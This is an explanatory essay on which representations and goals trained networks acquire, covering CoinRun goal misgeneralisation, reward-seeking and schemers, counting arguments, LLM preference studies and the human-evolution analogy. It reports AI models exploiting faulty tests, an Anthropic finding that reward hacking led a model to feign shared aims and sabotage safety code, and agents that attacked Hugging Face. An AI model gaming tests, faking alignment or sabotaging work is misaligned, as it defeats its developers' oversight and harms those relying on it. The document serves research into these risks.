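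Rules like this can give exact answers in combination. To add 36 and 59, a network might use one rule to narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, and another to work out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Only 95 fits both rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found a version of Anthropic's model Claude solved this sum partly with a rough rule for adding a number near 40 to one near 50.

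Kumar and colleagues describe a similar result for the board game Othello. A network trained only to predict legal moves represented the state of the board, which looked like a world model. Later work found that it updated this representation with many local rules. One rule was that if somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The network had information about the whole board, but apparently no general rule for capturing pieces.

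Gradient descent could easily produce such collections. A rough rule about the size of a sum lowers the loss immediately, whereas part of an addition algorithm may be useless without the rest. A fixed number of layers also leaves a network few steps for handling digits one after another.

Training sometimes replaces a patchwork with something more general. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. It learned nearly all the training questions within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost every new question wrong. After about 79,000 steps, it answered at least 99 per cent of new questions correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Regular patterns had been forming inside the network well before its answers improved, so what researchers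 find in a network can depend on when in training they examine it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that results from inside language models make it increasingly hard to maintain that these models rely only on shallow heuristics. The arithmetic results are compatible with this, since a model that adds numbers with partial rules may not do everything that way. Similarly, finding look-ahead in Leela does not show that it always looks ahead.

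### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and the tides. Kepler's description and Newton's law both predict where Mars will be next month, so correct predictions do not show which one somebody is using.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a test that can tell such cases apart. The researchers give a trained network a little information about a new task and observe how it extrapolates. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate consistently with the forces between the sun and the planets, even if it was trained only to predict positions.

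*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) summarises the result by saying that the network predicted orbits very accurately, but gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations. The same was true even of a network the size of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) trained on 20 billion units of data. The paper investigates why, and argues that the assumptions built into a network help determine which kind of world model it learns.

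The result is consistent with the proofs that capable agents must contain world models, because those proofs cover agents that can reach many different multi-step goals. This network only had to continue a sequence of positions, which did not require it to work out a force. However, Vafa and colleagues found that networks that scored higher on such tests also did better when trained further on new tasks that depend on the same world model. A shortcut that is good enough for the original objective can therefore be a disadvantage on later tasks.

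The test measures how a network extrapolates from a few examples, so it could miss information that the network contains but does not use in the new task.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most direct comparison between evolved and trained networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network produced each picture by calculating the colour of each point from its position. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. The program mutated and recombined the parents' networks, which started small and could gain neurons and connections over the generations. Users didn't need to aim for a particular picture, but they discovered thousands of recognisable ones, including a skull.

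Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout and random initial parameters. When they trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, it produced a picture that looked identical to the first network's.

Because the networks take only a position as input, each neuron's response can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. It built the skull from only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular patchworks, and the two sides did not match until the final layer.

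The researchers also changed one parameter at a time. In the evolved network, some of these changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas in the trained network they distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces. "Entangled" means features that should be independent affect each other.

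The trained network still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and changed many parameters at once in random directions. These tests address the objection that the network might be well organised in a way that does not line up with single neurons. A harder problem is that the skull is an unusually successful product of Picbreeder. Most possible networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs. Two other pictures, a butterfly and an apple, gave similar results, but three pictures are a small sample, and people had picked them out.

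### Is gradient descent responsible?

Evolution can produce messy networks too. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) asked whether setting a fixed target is harmful. According to Kumar and colleagues, networks evolved towards Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets ended up with more neurons and connections than the originals. The evolutionary method was the same as Picbreeder's, so Picbreeder's lack of a target may matter more than its lack of gradients.

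The order of discovery may explain why. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry came first, then something like a face, then a skull, so each new feature could build on the earlier ones. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start, and could lower its loss by improving either side separately.

A network's layout also affects how organised it becomes. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of an evolved network and retrained the rest by gradient descent. The resulting network was partly organised, with many symmetrical patterns. They also trained a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 parameters to 343 and made its patterns clearer. This worked best with a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

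Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its parameters one at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for instance, a skull. A parameter would pass this test even if it barely changed the picture, so the score measures robustness more directly than it measures whether a network has separate parts for separate features.

Picbreeder also depended on human taste, and people tend to like symmetry. Earle, Arulkumaran and Risi replaced the users with AI models that can interpret images (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull network bred by these models was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, but less cleanly organised than the one people had bred. So human breeders are not essential for reducing fracture, though the AI models may have learned similar tastes from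 their training data.

Natural selection, like Picbreeder, has no target design. But it selects for reproduction rather than for looking interesting, so we cannot assume that evolved brains are as tidy as the skull network. The comparison still suggests that the route to a solution can affect its internal structure, even when the final behaviour is the same.

Engineers may be able to change that route. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull comparison, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations. They trained the first network to do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress, which rewards regular patterns. A network trained to draw a butterfly became visibly more orderly. On division modulo 97, the fastest version learned a general solution in about a twelfth as many steps as a network with only the usual penalty on large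 parameters.

### When the inside affects later behaviour

Two networks that give the same output for every input can have internal differences that affect how they respond to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the absolute value function, whose graph is a V. They built a network by hand that stores the slope of both arms in one place, and compared it with networks trained in the ordinary way.

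They then trained each network on the right arm only, towards a different slope and then back, many times. In the hand-built network, one change can adjust both arms together, so the V keeps its shape. In an ordinary network, changes that fit the right arm tend to damage the left. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, and so did the networks from Picbreeder in a similar test with pictures. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the symmetry even in a hand-built network.

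It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They read this as a sign of separate procedures for different objects, though they tried each question only three times. The later GPT-4 got such sums right. It may have acquired a single procedure for counting, or enough separate ones to cover every case people tried, and it is impossible to tell which from its answers alone.

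## Which goals do trained networks acquire?

Training often does not determine a network's goal, because several goals lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. In small experiments, networks have learned to pursue things that were only correlated with reward. Large language models give fairly consistent answers when researchers make them choose between outcomes, but the answers change with context, and offering a model an outcome it prefers does not make it work better.

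### Five candidates

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. Some of the tests are faulty, so a program that doesn't work can occasionally pass. After training, the agent could have any of four kinds of goal, or no stable goal.

| What the agent pursues | Why training might favour it | What the agent does with a faulty test after release |
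|---|---|---|
| The intended goal, programs that work | Programs that work usually pass | Writes a working program and reports the fault |
| Reward itself | It leads to a high score on every task, including those with faulty tests | Exploits the fault if it expects a reward for doing so |
| A proxy goal, such as passing tests | A passed test is easier to recognise than a useful program | Exploits the fault even if nobody is handing out rewards |
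| An unrelated goal that a high score serves, such as gaining influence after release | An agent that wants to be released has a reason to score well | Does whatever serves the unrelated goal |
| Nothing stable | A collection of rules may score well enough and be easier to learn | Depends on the details of the situation |

AI safety researchers call an agent a schemer if it scores well in training for the sake of an unrelated goal.

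*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares such candidates by the actions each motive would lead to and how much those actions would help the motive keep its influence over the system that the company releases. In the example, wanting reward, wanting to pass tests and wanting influence after release all lead to programs that pass, so training favours all three. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results after release. The behavioral selection model also leaves out reflection, although a capable agent might think about its own motives and change them.

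### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on unintended goals used CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on many levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they later put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

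Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them in pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that simply falls apart in the new environment doesn't count, so their definition has two conditions. The agent must get a low reward, and its behaviour must satisfy:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is the agent's path. The left side is the probability of that path if the agent has a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability of the same path if the agent has a fixed behaviour that serves no goal, averaged over many such behaviours. Running to the right past every obstacle is much easier to explain as pursuing a goal than as a fixed behaviour that happens to end there.

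How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether the coin is its goal, because an agent running to the end will pick up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all. However, Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent for which the coin was invisible, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

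Small changes to the training levels can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if they moved it in 2 per cent of the training levels. Running to the end then fails to earn the reward in some levels, so gradient descent can correct that behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then found them anywhere in the level.

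Engineers can only vary what they think to vary, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, but nothing in its training determined whether it should pursue the colour or the shape. When then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

A useful step towards a goal can also become a goal. In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its rewards. Similarly, an animal's taste for sugar can persist where sugar is plentiful.

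Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be common because they are often easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may depend on simpler features, or the agent may come across it more often. Even in CoinRun, however, the agent's goal was hard to identify, because two parts of its network had learned different proxies. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that predicted future reward had learned to assign high value to a particular location.

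### Reward as an aim or as a shaping force

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reward will not primarily value reward for its own sake. Many people had assumed that they would. Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network, and the network need not receive it as an input. If engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever calculations led it to recognise the rubbish, approach it and put it away. In Turner's words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is.

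People who share this view often point out that natural selection did not give animals a general wish for fitness, so the inference from "selected for reward" to "wants reward" needs further argument.

Critics point out that rewards are rarely perfect. Suppose a programming agent trains on 1,000 tasks and can honestly solve 800 of them. The tests for 50 tasks are faulty, and the agent can honestly solve 40 of those tasks. An agent that only wants working programs passes 800 tests. An agent that wants reward passes 810, because it also exploits the faulty tests for the 10 tasks it can't solve. Training will tend to favour the second agent if it tries exploiting a fault at some point and nobody punishes it.

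This argument is strong evidence against the intended goal but weak evidence for reward as the goal, because an agent that just wants tests to pass would also pass 810. The critics need another reason to favor the reward-seeker, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two. Reward is a simple goal, and an agent that wants it can act on it directly, whereas a schemer has to work out each time that scoring well will serve its real aim. But the extra thinking may not be much of a disadvantage, since, as a reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* remarked, slowness can count against a way of thinking only if it leads to less reward.

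The two sides also disagree about what a clever agent would do if it understood its own training. In one example, an agent has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it finds, and a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. The agent might predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, and stay away so that it keeps seeking raspberries. People sometimes avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. Critics answer that an agent able to predict this could also predict the reward of 100, and would go and get it. The example was supposed to settle whether the agent chooses by predicted reward or by something else it has learned to value, but which side is right about the example depends on the answer to that question.

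The goals a trained network acquires probably depend on its design. If engineers build an agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, its goal is close to being reward. But it usually relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in the way the CoinRun agent's was. Turner's argument applies best to methods that simply make rewarded actions more likely.

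### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to fool programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and sometimes sabotaged code meant for AI safety research.

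None of this other misbehaviour had earned a reward. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. The same action with the same reward thus had different effects, depending on how the instructions described it. This result fits Turner's picture well, since training seems to have strengthened a broader way of thinking that led to the cheating, but it does not show that the model had acquired a lasting goal.

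The evaluation organisation METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. An agent could want to know this because it wants reward, because it has learned to care about scores, or because a good score would serve some other aim.

### Counting the possible goals

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out the main arguments for expecting schemers. One is a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal, such as building as many telescopes as possible or calculating prime numbers forever, would give a capable agent a reason to score well if it expected a high score to lead to influence later. Very many goals therefore lead to scheming, whereas few amount to doing what the developers intended. If many kinds of goal would score equally well, it would be surprising for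 training to avoid the largest group. Carlsmith does not assume that all goals are equally likely, and he puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, in which the large number of goals that lead to scheming is some reason to take it seriously.

Carlsmith's simplicity argument also starts from the observation that many goals would lead to scheming. With so many, some may be simpler than the intended goal, and networks are biased towards simple functions. But he doubts that this makes much difference, because a capable network already needs a concept of what its developers want in order to do its tasks, so adopting that as its goal might take very little extra description.

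Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that it would also prove that networks can't generalise. As with the small network of 128 possible inputs, a vast number of functions fit a typical set of training examples, and few of them do well on new inputs. Yet trained networks often do well on new inputs. They also object to picturing a goal as a separate component whose content training picks from a list. In their view, an agent's goals are a way of describing its patterns of behaviour.

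Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Gradient descent searches among parameter settings, and because of the bias towards simple functions, counting these settings predicts that networks will generalise, as they do. On this view, a counting argument about goals can still work if it counts parameter settings.

The chance that training finds the intended goal depends on whether goals or parameter settings are assumed to be equally likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 goals would lead to a high score and only one of them is intended. If each goal is equally likely, training finds the intended one 1 per cent of the time. If instead each high-scoring parameter setting is equally likely, and 900 of every 1,000 produce the intended goal, training finds it 90 per cent of the time. The intended goal could just as well have only 100 of every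 1,000 settings, and nobody has measured the proportion for a large network.

Another reader of *The behavioral selection model* made a similar point, that counting arguments are valid only with an account of which functions networks tend to compute before training. This seems right, so counting possible goals tells us little without one. But networks' success on new examples doesn't favour the intended goal either. A schemer would also do well on new examples of the kind it trained on, because it has a reason to.

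### Do language models have consistent preferences?

We can also ask trained models what they prefer and check whether the answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and made it choose one. They then looked for a utility, or score, for each outcome that would explain the choices. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model chooses x over y with probability:

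P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. If they differ by 2, it should do so 98 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles like the diner's preferences among soup, pasta and salad. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The utility they assigned to a gamble was also close to the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

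Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this. Mazeika and colleagues also tested for something like inclusive fitness. They described ways an AI might be copied and scored each by multiplying the benefit to the copies by their similarity to the original. The models' utilities rose moderately with this score.

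Later studies have questioned how much these results show, partly because the models had to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently rated lives in different countries as equally valuable when it had a neutral option, but ranked them when it did not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 language models gave neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time when they could. Even so, a model with no leaning should choose at random, and random choices would not produce the consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found. The forced choices may be measuring weak tendencies that a model would not usually act on.

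Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had each model compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version to that alternative. Each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven comparisons, and a sequence passed only if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

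On average, the models passed 59.5 per cent of sequences. They could usually identify the better version, picking it 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two directly. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small, medium and large GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent of sequences. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, though it made one other model less consistent.

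Even a small reversal fails the test, such as when a model chooses an outcome 10 times out of 20 and then chooses a slightly better version 9 times. But a model that gives the same answer to all seven versions passes. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, because its answers often changed little from one version to the next. Nearly all the models tended to favour better versions overall, so their preferences seem to have a general direction despite many local contradictions.

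Preferences also depend on what a model is doing when it expresses them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices to five models in a neutral setting and while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment the models compared countries, for instance by which had the more interesting culture. Changing the setting measurably changed the choices in 37 per cent of cases. All five models became more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes from different areas of life, the models' rankings stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that values one outcome at ten of another in a news article might value it at four,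 or twenty-five, in a Reddit post.

### Preferences as incentives

People usually work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They measured seven models' preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and could predict 94.4 per cent of new choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

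| Prompt for one entry | Prompt for the other entry | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model prefers | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund something harmful | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The models could produce better work, but they didn't do so when promised an outcome they preferred. This counts against the idea that their rankings of outcomes are goals in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that they have no goals. A model that aimed to do every legitimate task well would also ignore the promised outcome, and developers might want it to. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that some values do affect their work. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose those causes,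 whereas the rankings of countries and animals were mostly by-products of training.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Another way to look for goals is to study how AI systems fail. A system with the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while a system with no stable goal should make different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into two parts:

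error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

For example, suppose three assistants are supposed to book a meeting for 3 o'clock. The first always books 4 o'clock, so its squared bias is 1, and its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second books 2 o'clock half the time and 4 o'clock the other half. Its average is right, so its squared bias is 0, but its variance is 1, so its incoherence is 1. The third books 3 o'clock half the time and 5 o'clock the other half. Its squared bias and variance are both 1, so its incoherence is one half.

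Hägele and colleagues tested several language models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among runs on the same question, the longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, although about as accurate. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

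The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter. But an agent can't average over several attempts at sending an email or deleting a file, because the first attempt already takes effect.

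Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports this only for tasks where the score matches what people want. They point out that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models would get closer to the wrong target every time. Inconsistent errors can also come from a lack of knowledge, even in an agent that has a goal. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when she doesn't know an answer, and her guesses will vary. Analysing errors also can't reveal a schemer that answers every test question correctly, because it makes none.

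*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes an earlier survey of 15 people by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. None of the participants knew the hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities. In every category, the more intelligent entries tended to be ranked as less coherent.

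The impressions of eleven people are weak evidence about ants or governments. The rankings may also reflect how many things each entry does. A government runs schools, courts and an army, which often interfere with each other, while an ant does few things that could conflict. An observer could therefore see the ant as more coherent even if it only follows fixed rules and has no goal.

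## Does the prevalence of simple organisms weaken the argument from human evolution?

The prevalence of simple organisms does little to weaken the argument's central claim that an agent can understand what it was selected for and still want something else. Bacteria do not want anything, so they are not evidence about what agents with wants will do. However, they count against a different assumption, that optimisation usually produces agents with goals.

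### The argument step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection promotes genes only for leaving more copies, yet nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Evolution produced animals that enjoy things that tended to come before reproduction, such as fat and sugar. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already enjoyed. In principle, evolution could have produced people who cared only about inclusive fitness. They would eat because they had worked out that food leads to offspring, and they would give up sweets once sweets became harmful.

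Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, apply this to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human beings by how well their genes spread.
2. Human beings do not aim to spread their genes as widely as possible, although many of them now understand that selection shaped them this way.
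3. The difference mattered little in the ancestral environment, but it became large when people invented junk food and contraceptives.
4. Gradient descent also keeps whatever scores well, and nobody specifies or fully understands what it builds.
5. A capable AI may therefore pursue something other than its training objective, and the difference may become large once the AI has many more options.

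Soares stressed the third step when he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference during training became a big one after "a technological upgrade".

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, explains why selection would produce a proxy goal. A squirrel hoards nuts because it feels like hoarding nuts, and it may not know that this will leave it with food later. To hoard nuts as part of a plan to reproduce, it would need concepts such as winter and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any squirrel could have had those concepts. The instinct is also not very efficient, since a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70 per cent or more of the nuts they hide. Yudkowsky and Soares think that language models acquired an impulse to flatter people in much the same way, because training often rewarded flattery.

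These steps support the conclusion, which is only about what may happen. Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises to support the much stronger claim in the book's title. One is that some unintended goals will appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs, when it is too late to correct them. The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many environments, look inside it and retrain it. His objection mostly concerns these further premises and leaves open whether a single training run can produce an unintended goal.

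### One product among many

In November 2024, the argument from human evolution prompted tailcalled to point out that the "winner" of evolution depends on the weighting. If humans are to show what optimisation produces, it seems they should be a typical product, or at least the most successful one. tailcalled did not know of any weighting that put humans first, but thought one likely existed. Perhaps a trained AI will be a collection of heuristics that does its job well enough, with no goal of its own that could be wrong. tailcalled offered this as an unfinished line of thought.

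Readers suggested weightings that favour humans, such as the energy a species controls (including power stations and the fuel in cars) or its recent growth (the human population has boomed over the last 200,000 years). tailcalled considered weighting species by how well they withstand attempts to outcompete them, and noted that something even better at this might then replace humans. But if someone chose a weighting because it puts humans first, we can't use it to predict what training will produce.

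Another reader replied that the argument does not need humans to be evolutionary winners, and separated two claims. The first is that a learning process that rewards something can produce a creature that does not explicitly want that thing. Every animal is an example, though usually a trivial one, because most animals have no idea what fitness is. The second is that this can happen even if the creature understands both what was rewarded and how the process shaped it. Humans are the only known example, but one example is enough to show that it is possible, however many simple organisms there are.

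Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that humans are a typical product of evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that evolution restarted from something like a jellyfish would almost certainly produce different results. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to predict what an optimisation process will build.

However, people usually use the argument to suggest that drifting away from the objective is likely, not just possible. For that claim, it matters how many cases there are and which organisms count as cases.

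### Which organisms count as evidence

Suppose "drift" means that an agent able to understand its training objective ends up wanting something else. As an invented example, drift might be common, with a probability of 0.9 in each such agent, or less common, with a probability of 0.3. Bayes' rule says how an observation should change the odds that drift is common:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if drift is common ÷ probability if drift is less common)

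| Observation | Probability if drift is common | Probability if drift is less common | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans understand fitness but do not pursue it | 0.9 | 0.3 | Three times higher |
| A squirrel hoards nuts without any thought of fitness | About 1 | About 1 | Almost none |
| A bacterium has no goals | Same in both cases | Same in both cases | None |

Someone who started at even odds should now be 75 per cent confident that drift is common. The chance that the next such agent drifts rises from 60 per cent to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 75 per cent. Even 10³⁰ bacteria do not change either figure. Squirrels hardly change them, because an animal that cannot think about fitness would pursue something other than fitness whichever hypothesis is true.

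The main point of dispute is the factor of three. Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI because it passes on almost nothing except genes, so he would expect people to ignore fitness whether or not trained AIs tend to drift. If the two probabilities in the first row were 0.9 and 0.8, the human case would raise confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent.

Human evolution is also a single case. The eight billion people alive today inherited their basic wants from the same ancestors, so they are not independent tests. If ten unrelated lineages had each come to understand fitness and ignored it, the odds would rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In *The Standard Analogy*, a 2024 dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist defends relying on human evolution because it is the only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. That is a good reason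 to look at human evolution, but it is still only one case. Observer selection is less of a problem here than for the evolution of intelligence, because a species that consciously maximised its fitness could have asked the same question.

Bacteria do count as evidence about whether optimisation produces agents with goals at all. Suppose one hypothesis gives each lineage a 50 per cent chance of producing such agents, and another gives it a 5 per cent chance. Each lineage without them multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, which nearly halves them. Ten such lineages cut the odds to about one six-hundredth of their starting value, while one lineage that does produce agents with goals raises them only tenfold. The lineages have to be separate, because cells descended from the same ancestor are not independent trials, however many there are.

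But developers do not release a random product of optimisation. In the earlier example of a thousand training runs, only 20 produced planners, but planners made up 15 of the 20 systems that passed a hard test. If each planner has a 75 per cent chance of drifting, a new run has a 1.5 per cent chance of producing a planner with the wrong goal. A system that has passed the test has a 56 per cent chance of being one. (This assumes that the test does not itself screen out planners with the wrong goal.)

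If 150 of the heuristics had passed instead of 5, the 56 per cent figure would fall to about 7 per cent. So tailcalled's challenge is strong wherever heuristics can do the job. It is much weaker where developers select for success at long and varied tasks, because agents need a world model to do well at those. Heuristics can also go wrong, as they did in the flattering language models, though such failures need not involve pursuing a goal.

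### Is fitness a target?

The writer Kaj Sotala rejects the first step of the argument. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself a trait that selection favours. The traits that selection does favour depend on the environment and keep changing. For example, bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote can spread by killing their rivals. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. The antidote is then a waste too, and once bacteria lose it, the poison works again and the cycle can restart.

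Sotala also imagines breeding moths for pale wings. A hundred moths carry 120 copies of a gene's pale version and 80 of its dark version. The breeder lets most of the paler moths reproduce, and they pass on 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing the new copies by the old gives the pale version a fitness of 45 (5,400 ÷ 120) and the dark version a fitness of 32.5 (2,600 ÷ 80). The breeder was trying to produce pale moths, and these values measure how strongly she favoured them, so it would be odd to say that she was trying to produce fitness.

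On this view, selection gave people a mixture of particular desires, including those for children, sex and the pleasure of making things, and people still have them. Sotala is wary of drawing conclusions about AI from evolution, but he thinks the comparison is mildly encouraging if anything. Developers can keep training an AI towards the same goal, so it might continue to want it at least as reliably as people want children.

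One reply is that we could equally say gradient descent has no single target, since each step follows the slope of the loss on the current batch of examples. Another reply is that old motives can have new effects. Curiosity, sympathy and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Similarly, the CoinRun agent was still doing what training had strengthened when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

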